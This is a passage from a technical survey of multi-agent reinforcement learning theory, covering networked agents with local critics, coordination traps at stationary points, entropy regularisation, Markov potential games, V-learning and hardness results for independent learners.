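In a wireless network, who interferes with whom varies from moment to moment, and a transmitter can disturb receivers that are out of range of its messages. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems*, let the interaction graph change at every step while a fixed underlying graph defines distance. Let $X$ be the number of steps before some chain of links could carry an effect from outside the $k$-hop neighbourhood to agent $i$'s reward. The truncation error is then at most

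$$\mu(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{X}]}{1-\gamma}$$

If links never exceed a certain length, $\mu(k)$ shrinks exponentially with $k$. If long links do occur, but with a probability that falls exponentially with their length, it shrinks almost as fast, as $\rho^{k/\log k}$. If the probability doesn't fall with length, even rare long links can keep $\mu(k)$ large. For example, if some agent outside the neighbourhood affects agent $i$'s reward with probability 0.1 at each step, however large $k$ is, then with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards up to 1, $\mu(k)$ never falls below about 5.3.

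Lin and colleagues prove that a version of Scalable Actor Critic learns a near-optimal local policy in this setting, again meaning an approximate stationary point. They assume that each step's links are independent of the last step's, which they list as a limitation. The assumption fails when, for example, a parked lorry causes interference for many steps. Only the interaction graph is random, so the agents still have to exchange training data reliably within $k$ hops.

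### What agents lose by acting on local data

An agent can estimate its long-run reward accurately and still act badly because it lacks information. Suppose it earns 1 whenever its action matches its neighbour's current state, which is 0 or 1 at random. The decay property holds whether or not the agent's policy uses the neighbour's state, but the agent earns 1 if it does and only 0.5 on average if it uses the agent's own state alone.

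In *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2022) let each agent act on the states of all agents within $k$ hops, and compare the result with the best policy that uses the global state. Agents alternate between estimating truncated Q-functions and shifting their policies towards actions with higher estimates. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best centralised policy shrinks as a power of $1/(k+1)$, which is a stronger kind of guarantee than convergence to a stationary point. However, agents need fresh data from up to $k$ hops away whenever they act, and the model assumes that these data arrive without delay.

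The proof requires a discount factor below 0.8, row sums of $C$ below 0.5, and a large bonus for acting at random, called *entropy regularisation*. With two actions, rewards up to 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, the weight on this bonus must be at least 109. The maximum reward is then negligible next to the bonus, and the optimal policy under the regularised objective is close to a coin flip. In a team of ten, the paper's bounds imply that no agent picks its preferred action more than about 50.04% of the time, so it is unsurprising that agents can ignore distant information. The convergence theorem for the algorithm requires a weight almost seven times larger.

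Zhang and colleagues consider the limit on the discount factor an artefact of their proof. Their algorithm also worked well outside the range that the theory covers in a simulation of a process spreading over a network. They believe the limits on coupling and randomness are hard to avoid.

### Continuous states and actions

A table can't hold an entry for every value of a continuous quantity such as temperature, voltage or speed. In *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (July 2026), Wang, Dai and colleagues replaced the table with a weighted sum of randomly chosen cosine functions of the neighbourhood's states and actions.

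They also show that the decay is slower when agents see farther. If agents react to what they see $v$ hops away, an effect can travel $v+1$ hops per step, and the guaranteed rate worsens from $\gamma$ to $\gamma^{1/(v+1)}$. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the critic must include agents up to 51 hops away to bring the error down to 0.1 if agents see only themselves, and up to 101 hops away if they also see their neighbours.

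The algorithm reaches an approximate stationary point among local policies, with errors from truncation, the limited number of cosines and leaving out distant rewards. The proof requires influence to fade faster than the number of agents grows with distance. This always holds on a line. The condition uses the largest number of neighbours any agent has, which is four on a grid, so there it requires a decay rate below 1/3. Discounting alone won't provide that at realistic discount factors.

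The learning is also less decentralised than the policies. Each agent must know how nearby agents respond to their inputs, and all agents train on a shared set of independent samples. A simulator can supply these, but operators can't restart a running power grid for every sample.

### Agents that move

The distances between robots or drones change as they move. In *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP*, DeWeese and Qu (2024) place agents in a space where each can move at most one unit per step. Two agents affect each other's rewards only within a distance $R$, for example by colliding. Agents can communicate directly within a larger distance $V$, or through a chain of other agents, and each connected group chooses its actions together.

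Agents in different groups are more than $V$ apart. Even if they head straight for each other, the gap closes by only two units per step, so they can't affect each other's rewards for at least

$$\left\lfloor\frac{V-R}{2}\right\rfloor$$

steps. With $R=2$ and $V=12$ that is five steps, enough time to notice each other and coordinate before anything is at stake. Every two extra units of visibility add a step, and discounting makes the later effects worth less. DeWeese and Qu prove that the loss compared with full observation shrinks exponentially as $V$ grows, and they give a matching lower bound up to constant factors. At a discount factor of 0.9, though, cutting the loss tenfold takes about 44 more units of visibility.

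These results are for planning, where policies are computed from a known model. They avoid the worst-case hardness of Dec-POMDPs because agents that can't see each other have no immediate reason to coordinate. Policies for small groups also take much less memory. With six agents on 100 positions, a deterministic policy needs 30,000 entries if the agents are split into three fixed pairs, compared with a trillion for a joint policy over all six.

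In the original model, agents can't block one another's movement. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025) extends the theory to collisions that restrict movement, and to rewards given only when a whole formation is in position. DeWeese and Qu assume that every agent in a group immediately knows the state of every other, however long the chain that links them. In dense traffic, one chain could link every vehicle in the city, which would make the "local" policy a central one.

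## Proofs about cooperating agents that each improve only their own policy

Most guarantees for learning on a network cover only convergence to a stationary point, a joint policy at which every agent's gradient is zero. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses two small examples to show how poor such a point can be, even when all agents share one objective and estimate every value exactly.

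### Stuck on the worse convention

The first example is the left-or-right game from the section on averaging, with $a$ for right and $b$ for left. The team earns 2 for $(a,a)$, 1 for $(b,b)$ and 0 for a mismatch. If agents 1 and 2 play $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the average reward is

$$J(p,q)=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p-q+3pq$$

Agent 1's gradient is $3q-1$ and agent 2's is $3p-1$. If $p$ and $q$ both start below 1/3, both gradients are negative, and the agents drift towards always playing $b$.

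A central learner would assign a probability $x$ to each of the four joint actions. Its expected reward is $2x_{aa}+x_{bb}$, which is linear and so has no suboptimal local maxima. Starting from $(b,b)$, it can move 1% of the probability to $(a,a)$ and raise the expected reward from 1 to 1.01. If two separate agents each play $a$ 1% of the time, they both play it only once in 10,000 steps on average and mismatch in nearly 2% of steps, so the expected reward falls to about 0.98.

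The outcome depends on the starting point. If the agents take small gradient steps directly on $p$ and $q$, they end up at 1 whenever $p+q$ starts below 2/3. This region covers 22% of all starting points, but not the common choice of 50% each.

This game has only one state, so Zhang and colleagues also build a version that fits the networked model. Each agent can wait at home for a reward of 1 per step, or set out for a meeting place where it gets nothing until the other arrives. Once both are there, they usually move to a state that gives each of them a reward of 10. The team averages 6.18 per step if both always try to set out, and 1.87 if both always try to wait. But if both rarely set out, an agent that does is nearly always alone, so gradient learning makes both set out even less.

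Neither agent can improve on $(b,b)$ by itself. The *Nash gap* of agent $i$ measures this:

$$\text{NashGap}_i=\sup_{\pi_i'}J(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-J(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

An agent's gap is the most it could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. At $(b,b)$ both gaps are zero, so the team is at a Nash equilibrium, although it earns half of what it could.

### A zero gradient with a better policy available

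A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a zero Nash gap if an agent can't see the relevant state. In the second example, agent 2 sits at one of three positions in a row, L, M and R. Agent 1 picks "left" or "right", which moves agent 2 one position that way unless it is already at that end. The team earns 1 at either end and 0 in the middle. Agent 1 never sees the position, and agent 2 has no choices to make.

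If agent 1 picks left with probability $p$, the average reward is

$$J(p)=1-\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p(1-p)}$$

This is 2/3 at $p=1/2$, where the gradient is zero by symmetry, and 10/13 at $p=1/4$, so the Nash gap is at least 4/39, or about 0.10. Agent 1 could do better still by almost always picking right, which keeps agent 2 at the right-hand end and brings the reward close to 1.

This example is weaker evidence about learning than the coordination game, because $p=1/2$ is the worst policy available. A learner with noisy gradients would soon move away from $p=1/2$ in one direction or the other and improve from there. The example proves that a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a small Nash gap, but it doesn't show that learners get stuck.

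Hidden state can also leave an agent stuck at a poor policy because small changes to that policy make it worse. DeWeese and Qu (2026) illustrate this in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* with a single agent that moves between a left and a right place without seeing which one it is in. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and each crossing costs 2. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 60% chance of starting on the left, always going left has a total expected cost of 5.4, compared with 1.2 for always going right. But an agent that always goes left does worse if it occasionally goes right, because it then incurs a cost of 2 to cross and another 2 to return.

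### Why better value estimates don't help

In the coordination game, the agents drift towards $b$ even if both know the full reward table. Neither agent's gradient includes the gain from switching together, because each gradient is computed with the other agent's policy fixed.

In the three-position example at $p=1/2$, picking left has an advantage of +1/3 at L, 0 at M and −1/3 at R. Agent 2 spends a third of its time at each position, so the advantages average to zero. This would happen even if the critic took the position as input and computed all three advantages correctly, because the actor must use the same probability at all three positions.

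More communication during training, or a critic that covers more of the network, therefore solves neither problem. Letting the actor see the state would solve the second problem but not the first, where there is only one state.

### The finite-sample bound, term by term

Zhang and colleagues therefore aim for a stationary point in their main theorem, which covers long-run average rewards. As in Scalable Actor Critic, each agent acts on its own state and learns from data within $k$ hops, but its critic is a weighted sum of features instead of a table. To learn, it needs its own reward and the states, actions and critic values of agents up to $k$ hops away.

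Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the actor's and critic's step sizes and $\delta$ the larger of the two. After $T$ steps, the average squared length of the gradient is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\alpha T}+\frac{1}{\beta T}+\beta\ln\frac1\delta+\alpha\ln^2\frac1\delta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta^2}+\varepsilon_{\text{FA}}^2+\rho^{2(k+1)}$$

- $1/(\alpha T)$ and $1/(\beta T)$ are what remains of the actor's and critic's initial errors.
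- $\beta\ln(1/\delta)$ comes from updating the critic on single samples, each of which resembles the one before.
- $\alpha\ln^2(1/\delta)$ comes from policies changing while the learner still relies on samples from slightly older ones.
- $\alpha^2/\beta^2$ is the cost of a moving target. It is small if the critic learns much faster than the actor.
- $\varepsilon_{\text{FA}}$ is the error that remains because the features can't represent the neighbourhood's values exactly.
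- $\rho^{2(k+1)}$ comes from ignoring agents more than $k$ hops away, whose influence fades at rate $\rho$ by the exponential decay property.

Step sizes proportional to $T^{-3/5}$ for the actor and $T^{-2/5}$ for the critic balance the terms that depend on training. Those terms shrink roughly as $T^{-2/5}$, so making them ten times smaller takes about 300 times as many steps. The last two terms don't shrink with training. A larger neighbourhood reduces the distance term, but the same number of features then has to describe more agents, which may increase the feature error.

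The proof assumes that agents affect one another weakly, as in the earlier average-reward theory. It also assumes that the effect of the whole system's starting state fades at a uniform rate under every policy.

### How much entropy removes the traps

To get past stationary points, Zhang and colleagues use entropy regularisation, as in localised policy iteration. The bonus for acting at random is $\iota$ times the entropy of each agent's policy, $-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, averaged over the agent's local states with fixed weights. Entropy is concave and peaks when all actions are equally likely. A large enough bonus therefore smooths out the traps and leaves a single peak. The theorem requires

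$$\iota\,\omega_{\min}>\bar L_J$$

where $\omega_{\min}$ is the smallest weight on any local state and $\bar L_J$ limits how sharply the reward can curve upwards. Each action must also keep some minimum probability throughout training. The agents' final policies then approach the best value of reward plus bonus, apart from the sampling, feature and distance errors.

In the coordination game, where the single state has weight 1, the effect of the bonus is easy to calculate:

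| Bonus weight $\iota$ | Each agent plays $a$ | Team reward without the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0, both starting below 1/3 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.35 | 99.7% | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 91% | 1.66 |
| 1.5 | 66% | 0.98 |

An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.35 already keeps the team from getting stuck on the worse convention, with almost no loss of reward. Above 0.75, the whole objective is concave. The theorem's condition counts only part of the entropy's curvature, so here it requires a weight above 1.5, at which the team gets less reward than it would if it were stuck on the worse convention. The theorem therefore doesn't cover modest bonuses, though they may well help in practice.

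### Neighbourhood size against number of features

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues illustrates the conflict between the last two terms of the bound. Each agent is a machine that receives a reward of 1 per step when healthy. Doing maintenance reduces its reward by 0.2 and raises its own chance of being healthy by one percentage point. If all its neighbours did maintenance in the previous step, its chance rises by 75 points. Each agent's reward is about 0.68 per step if every agent always does maintenance, and about 0.05 if none does.

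They trained agents on lines of 8 to 64 and grids of 9 to 64, for 3,000 steps with three random seeds per size. Mean rewards per agent were:

| Network and critic | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, 16 features | 0.057 | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.392 |
| Line, full table | 0.057 | 0.369 | 0.173 | 0.057 |
| Grid, 8 features | 0.058 | 0.625 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Grid, 64 features | 0.058 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
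| Grid, full table | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

With $k=0$, agents never learn to cooperate, because the benefit goes to neighbours whose rewards they don't observe. One hop ($k=1$) is enough, since maintenance directly affects only neighbours. Larger neighbourhoods don't help here, and they worsen performance when the critic has too few features to describe them. The full table performs poorly because 3,000 steps are too few to fill it.

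Some of the intermediate averages combine successful and failed runs. On the 8-by-8 grid with 32 features and $k=2$, the mean was 0.263, which is what one cooperative and two uncooperative runs would give.

Zhang and colleagues chose this environment from five candidates because it showed the trade-off well, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. All agents also shared one set of actor and critic parameters, which requires more coordination than the theorem's algorithm does. An agent's local state includes its own last action, so the agent fully controls part of its next state, and the experiment therefore doesn't meet the theorem's weak-coupling condition.

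### What agents can reach if they all see the state

Stronger results exist for independent learners that observe the global state. In all the algorithms below, each agent sees that state, its own actions and its own reward or cost, but not its teammates' actions.

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed the optimistic Q-learning mentioned at the start, in which estimates can only rise:

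$$Q_i(s,a_i)\leftarrow\max\Big\{Q_i(s,a_i),\;r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\Big\}$$

Once both matching pairs have occurred in the coordination game, each agent's estimates are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so both agents choose $a$. To avoid mismatches when several joint actions are equally good, each agent keeps its current choice until its highest estimate improves.

The guarantee doesn't extend to random environments. If playing $b$ together gives a reward of 3 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, its average reward is still 1, but the estimate for $b$ rises to 3 and both agents settle on $b$.

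*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) handles randomness by keeping the environment stationary while agents learn. Ordinary Q-learners can oscillate forever because they all adapt at once. In this method, agents learn in long phases, and each follows one baseline policy throughout a phase, apart from occasional random actions. Q-learning then works as it does for a single agent. At the end of the phase, an agent keeps its policy if it is close to a best reply. If not, the agent switches to a near-best reply with some fixed probability and otherwise keeps its current policy.

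This reluctance to switch means the agents don't have to take turns. Suppose one agent plays $a$ and the other plays $b$. Each agent's best reply is to copy the other, but if both switch, they mismatch again. If each switches with probability 1/2, half the time exactly one of them switches and they match. But they are as likely to match on $b$ as on $a$, and once they match on $b$, neither has a reason to switch.

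Arslan and Yüksel prove that as the phases get longer, the probability that the team is at a Nash equilibrium approaches 1. The theorem covers all teams with finitely many states and actions, provided every state is reachable from every other. The agents don't need to know that teammates exist, but someone has to give them a common schedule, because the phases must start and end together.

*Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) points out that the equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best one. Its method therefore gives each agent a memory of its recent scores, which the agent uses to estimate the lowest cost it can achieve. The agent explores other policies more when its current cost is higher than this estimate. A team that has earned 2 from $(a,a)$ won't stay at $(b,b)$, which earns 1. With this change,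 independent learners converge to the best joint policy even in random environments, which Yongacoglu and colleagues describe as the first such guarantee.

The agents have to find the best joint policy by chance before they can recognise it. With two agents, ten states and two actions per agent, there are $2^{20}$ deterministic joint policies, just over a million, so convergence could take extremely long.

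### Markov potential games

Simultaneous gradient steps also have a guarantee, in a class of games that includes all fully observed teams. A *Markov potential game* has a single function $\Phi$, the potential, that registers every agent's gains. If agent $i$ changes its policy from $\pi_i$ to $\pi_i'$ and the others keep theirs, then its expected total reward $V^i$ changes by exactly as much as the potential:

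$$V^i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-V^i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})=\Phi(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})-\Phi(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})$$

When all agents share one reward, the potential $\Phi$ is the team's value. Agents may also have different rewards, as long as each agent's value equals $\Phi$ plus a term that the agent can't influence.

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves that if every agent follows the gradient of its own value $V^i$, the team reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium. The gradient of $V^i$ with respect to agent $i$'s policy equals that of the potential $\Phi$, so the agents together increase the potential as a central learner would and come close to a stationary point. With the others' policies fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which it sees the whole state. There, a near-zero gradient means a near-optimal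 policy, provided that the starting states cover everything the agent might need to visit, so every agent's Nash gap is small. In the three-position example, the agent can't see the state, and a near-zero gradient no longer guarantees a near-optimal policy.

With exact gradients, the agents need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates to bring every Nash gap below $\epsilon$. If they estimate gradients from sampled runs, the bound rises to $1/\epsilon^6$, so a tenfold smaller gap could take a million times as many updates.

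The constants in these bounds grow with the number of states. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, remove the explicit dependence on that number from the $1/\epsilon^2$ bound. With linear function approximation they need about $1/\epsilon^5$ samples, even if there are infinitely many states. They bound the *Nash regret*, which takes the largest Nash gap of any agent at each update and averages it over all $T$ updates:

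$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i\,\text{NashGap}_i(\pi^{(t)})$$

If this average is at most $\epsilon$, then at least one of the joint policies reached during learning is an $\epsilon$-approximate equilibrium. The agents can't easily tell which one, since none of them observes the others' gaps. The joint policy $(b,b)$ in the coordination game has a Nash gap of zero, so neither theorem rules it out.

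### Trying a policy for several steps

DeWeese and Qu attribute some bad local optima to the fact that an ordinary gradient measures the effect of each change over only one step. In the two-place example, suppose the agent goes right with a tiny probability $\theta$. The probability that it goes right twice in a row is $\theta^2$, which is negligible next to $\theta$. The gradient therefore reflects only the effect of a single step to the right followed by a return to the old policy. Starting from the left place, this has a cost of 6.8, compared with 5 for staying.

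Their *k-step policy gradient* tests changes for longer. (Here $k$ counts time steps, not hops.) During training, the algorithm draws a complete deterministic joint policy $\pi$ from a distribution $\tilde\pi$, follows it for $k$ steps and then draws again. The gradient of the expected cost is

$$\nabla J^k=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q^k(s,\pi)\,\nabla\log\tilde\pi(\pi)\big]$$

where $Q^k(s,\pi)$ is the cost of following $\pi$ for $k$ steps from state $s$ and then returning to random draws. With $k=3$, going right from the left place costs 5.07, almost the same as staying. From the right place it costs 3.07 instead of 6. On balance the change now pays off, and the agent escapes.

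Let costs lie between $-g$ and $g$. DeWeese and Qu prove that after $T$ updates, the expected cost of a policy drawn from $\tilde\pi$ exceeds that of the best deterministic policy in the allowed class by at most

$$\frac{8\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\,g+\frac{C}{T}$$

where $C$ depends on the smoothness of the problem and the starting point. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $g=1$, no two policies can differ by more than 20, and the first term drops below 20 only at $k=14$. At $k=42$ it is below 1.

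Much smaller values of $k$ are enough in the paper's examples. In one, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and each sees only its own last number. Together they receive 3 per step if both choose 0 and 10 if both choose 1, and each loses 5 whenever it changes its number. Always choosing 0 is a stationary point worth 24.2, while always choosing 1 is worth 95.8. Starting from two zeros, staying at 0 is worth 30. Trying 1 for one step lowers that to 18, but trying it for three steps raises it to 31.7, so the k-step gradient escapes the stationary point from $k=3$ onwards. In another example, two agents that see each other only at close range must give up a nearby reward of 5 per step for a distant one of 18, and they incur a penalty for leaving. Escaping then takes $k=7$.

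With this method, training is no longer decentralised. The distribution $\tilde\pi$ covers joint policies, so the agents' draws can be correlated. In the coordination game this makes the reward linear again and removes the trap even at $k=1$, as a central learner would. Separate agents could produce such draws only by sharing random numbers, and the number of joint policies multiplies with each added agent. The two-agent examples already have 16 and 576 joint policies. After training, each agent can follow its part of the chosen policy using only its own observations, so this is centralised training with decentralised execution. The theorem also assumes exact gradients, and DeWeese and Qu leave learning in an unknown environment to future work.

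## Proofs about independent learners with different rewards

When agents have different rewards, there may be no joint policy that is best for all of them, so most proofs aim for an equilibrium instead. Outside special cases such as Markov potential games, independent gradient learning is not guaranteed to reach one. The best general results are for learning methods in which each agent tries to limit its regret.

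### Regret and two kinds of equilibrium

Suppose two wireless devices with different owners share a channel. In each round, each device transmits or waits. A device earns 2 if it transmits alone and 0 if it waits. If both transmit, both lose their packets and the energy they spent. The table lists device 1's reward first:

| | Device 2 transmits | Device 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Device 1 transmits** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
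| **Device 1 waits** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

An agent's *regret* is the difference between what its best single action would have earned over all rounds so far and what the agent actually earned. If device 2 transmits in four rounds out of ten and device 1 always waits, device 1 earns nothing. It would have earned 6 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 8 by always transmitting, so its regret is 8, or 0.8 per round.

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one device always transmits and the other always waits. In the third, each transmits with probability 2/3, and both earn 0 on average.

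The devices can share the channel fairly if they both see the same coin flip. Device 1 transmits on heads and device 2 on tails, so each earns 1 on average. A device that ignored the coin and always transmitted would earn 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and one that always waited would earn 0. This makes the arrangement a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE), a probability distribution $P$ over joint actions from which no agent gains by committing to a fixed action beforehand:

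$$\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[r_i(a,a_{-i})\big]-\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[r_i(a_i,a_{-i})\big]\le 0\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward. With $\epsilon$ in place of 0, the equilibrium is approximate. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, but a Nash equilibrium has to be a product policy, and the coin flip isn't one.

In one-shot games, where the state never changes, agents can reach a CCE without exchanging messages if each uses a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero. One example is Hedge, which chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is the total reward the action would have earned so far and $\eta$ is a learning rate. Its average regret falls as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, whatever the other agents do. Other versions need only the reward of the action taken.

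If every agent's average regret is at most $\epsilon$, the record of all rounds is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE, because an agent's average regret is the most it could gain on average by playing one fixed action against a randomly chosen past round. If the two devices take turns transmitting, each round uses a product policy, but the record has the same distribution as the coin flip.

The guarantee applies to the record of play, and the agents' current policies may keep cycling. Garrido-Merchán also warns that people often credit no-regret learning with reaching *correlated equilibria*, which are stricter because an agent can't gain by switching even after it learns which action it is supposed to take. The two definitions coincide in one-shot games where each agent has two actions, as in the channel game, but not in general.

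### V-learning

A Markov game is harder because actions also change the state. Running Hedge with each policy as a single action is impractical because Hedge needs a weight for every policy. With ten states, ten steps and two actions, an agent has $2^{100}$ deterministic policies even if it has no memory.

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, avoid this by running a small no-regret algorithm for each state and step. Their agents play episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. Each agent observes the global state, its own action and its own reward. It keeps a value $V_h(s)$ and a policy for each state $s$ and step $h$, and does the following:

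1. It starts with the highest possible values, $V_h(s)=H+1-h$, and with policies that choose all actions equally often.
2. In state $s$ at step $h$, it draws an action from its policy, then observes its reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
3. It moves $V_h(s)$ towards $r+V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t$ with step size $(H+1)/(H+t)$. Here $t$ counts visits to this state at this step, and $\beta_t$ is a bonus for exploration that shrinks with $t$. It never lets the value exceed its starting level.
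4. It gives the action a loss of $(H-r-V_{h+1}(s'))/H$ and passes this to the no-regret algorithm for that state and step, which adjusts the policy.

In a ten-step game, an action that earns 1 and leads to a state worth 4 has a loss of 0.5. An action that earns nothing and leads to a state worth 1 has a loss of 0.9, so the agent will choose it less often.

The other agents' learning makes these losses drift, but the no-regret algorithm tolerates losses that change arbitrarily. An agent therefore only has to compare its own actions, and it doesn't need a table with an entry for every joint action. With $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per agent, V-learning finds an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE after about

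$$\frac{H^5SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The earlier centralised bound that Jin and colleagues cite is $H^4S^2\prod_iA_i/\epsilon^2$, where $A_i$ is agent $i$'s number of actions. For ten agents with ten actions each, ten states, ten steps and $\epsilon=1$, the two formulas give ten million and $10^{16}$ episodes.

### Why the agents need the same random numbers

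V-learning's agents play the equilibrium by replaying their training records, since their final policies are not the equilibrium. They first draw a random training episode $k$. At each step, they draw at random one of the visits to the current state before episode $k$ and act on the policies they had at that time. The episode of that visit becomes $k$ for the next step.

All the agents have to draw the same episodes. Suppose the two devices took turns transmitting during training. If each picks a past round independently, they pick rounds of the same kind only half the time. A quarter of the time both transmit and a quarter both wait, so each earns 0.25 on average instead of 1.

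Jin and colleagues solve this by broadcasting one random seed before the agents execute the policy. The agents don't need to exchange messages during training. In two-agent zero-sum games, they don't need the seed either, because V-learning finds an approximate Nash equilibrium that each agent can play independently.

The replayed policy depends on earlier draws as well as on the current state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) gives an algorithm, SPoCMAR, whose output is a *Markov policy*, which depends only on the current state and step. But SPoCMAR needs shared random numbers during training too, because the agents explore hard-to-reach states by replaying joint policies that they learned earlier, and these are already correlated. The bound on episodes is also much higher, $H^{10}S^3A/\epsilon^3$, or $10^{14}$ in the example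 above. Daskalakis and colleagues show that finding a Markov policy that also uses the same rule at every step is computationally hard, even for two agents that take turns.

### Low regret without a seed is hard

If the agents had low regret throughout training, the training record would be a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) and they wouldn't need a seed. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret against the best alternative policy, including policies that use memory.

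Two of their results rely on the complexity class PPAD. It contains search problems that always have a solution but that researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm can solve in general. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is one of the hardest problems in the class. The results are:

- **Two agents with Markov policies.** No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret for both agents, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time solution.
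- **Three agents with any policies.** The same holds if the agents can use memory, under the slightly stronger assumption that randomised algorithms can't solve PPAD either.
- **Many agents in an unknown game.** With $m$ agents, an algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with $m$, however much computing power it has. Each query reveals the exact rewards and transition probabilities for one state and joint action. This result needs no unproved assumption.

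V-learning runs in polynomial time and uses Markov policies during training, so the first result implies that it can't guarantee low regret in that phase.

### The reduction from Nash equilibrium

The proof relies on an agent's ability to learn from watching the others during an episode. In matching pennies, each agent shows heads or tails. Agent 1 wins 1 from agent 2 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose a random draw picks one of the four possible pairs with equal probability. Each agent earns 0 on average whether it follows the draw or commits to one side in advance, so the draw is a CCE of the one-shot game.

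If the agents play ten rounds with the same pair, agent 1 can watch agent 2's coin in the first round and copy it in the other nine, which earns 9 on average. The mixture is no longer an equilibrium, because switching between product policies at random protects an agent only until the other works out which policy is in use.

Foster and colleagues apply this to an arbitrary two-player game by building a Markov game that repeats it many times and whose states reveal past actions. Suppose an algorithm outputs a list of $T$ product policies whose equal mixture is an approximate CCE. A deviating agent can give each policy on the list a weight and raise the weights of those that predict the other agent's actions well. Within a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of $T$, it predicts those actions almost as well as if it knew which policy was in use, and it can then play a best reply.

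If none of the listed policies were close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game at any step, at least one agent would gain substantially from deviating in this way, and the mixture would not be a CCE. So at least one listed policy must be an approximate Nash equilibrium at some step, and a program can find it by checking them all. A fast algorithm for achieving low regret would therefore give a fast algorithm for finding approximate Nash equilibria.

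This argument could fail for agents with memory, because they could punish anyone who deviates. To prevent that, Foster and colleagues add a third agent, the "kibitzer", which names one of the players and an action. The kibitzer receives whatever that player would gain by switching to that action, and the player loses the same amount. The kibitzer can always get a payoff of at least 0, so the others can't deter it by threatening punishment. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard for only two agents with memory.

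### What a message channel would change

These lower bounds also apply to a central program that controls every agent, provided it outputs a list of product policies that isn't exponentially long. The first two results hold even if the program knows the whole game. Giving the agents more information therefore can't remove the obstacle if they still randomise separately.

If the program may output correlated policies, the problem becomes easy for a small, fixed number of agents. The program can work backwards from the last step and compute a CCE at each state with a linear program. The difficulty for independent learners in these proofs therefore comes from their lack of correlation.

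Agents can use a shared random seed to coordinate their actions. Foster and colleagues point out that agents can run V-learning for the first $T^{2/3}$ of $T$ episodes, or 10,000 out of a million, and replay the resulting equilibrium for the rest. Their total regret then grows only as $T^{2/3}$, so their average regret per episode approaches zero as $T$ increases.

On a communication graph, one agent could choose the seed and its neighbours could relay it. The agents could then generate further shared random numbers themselves. They would still need to see the global state, however. V-learning's agents draw the same past visit because they have all counted the same visits. If each agent saw only its own part of the network, their counts and draws would differ.

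### Weaker goals and special games

One way around the hardness results is to measure regret only against Markov policies. Foster and colleagues cite a 2022 algorithm by Erez and colleagues whose total regret by this measure grows as $T^{3/4}$. They also give a two-step example in which an agent can have zero regret by this measure and still miss a third of the available reward. Agent 2 picks action 1 or 2 at random and repeats it at the second step. Agent 1 earns 1/2 at the first step if agent 2 picked action 1, and another 1/2 at the second step if it matches agent 2's action. If agent 1 remembers its first reward, it can infer which action to match and earn 3/4 on average, whereas every Markov policy averages 1/2.

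Another option is to accept slower learning. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) gives an algorithm that needs no shared random numbers and limits regret even against policies with memory. It updates policies for early steps slowly and those for later steps quickly, so the mix of situations that the later policies face changes only gradually. The error falls as $T^{-3/(3H+1)}$, so halving it takes about 1,300 times as many episodes when each has ten steps, and 1.3 million times as many when each has twenty.

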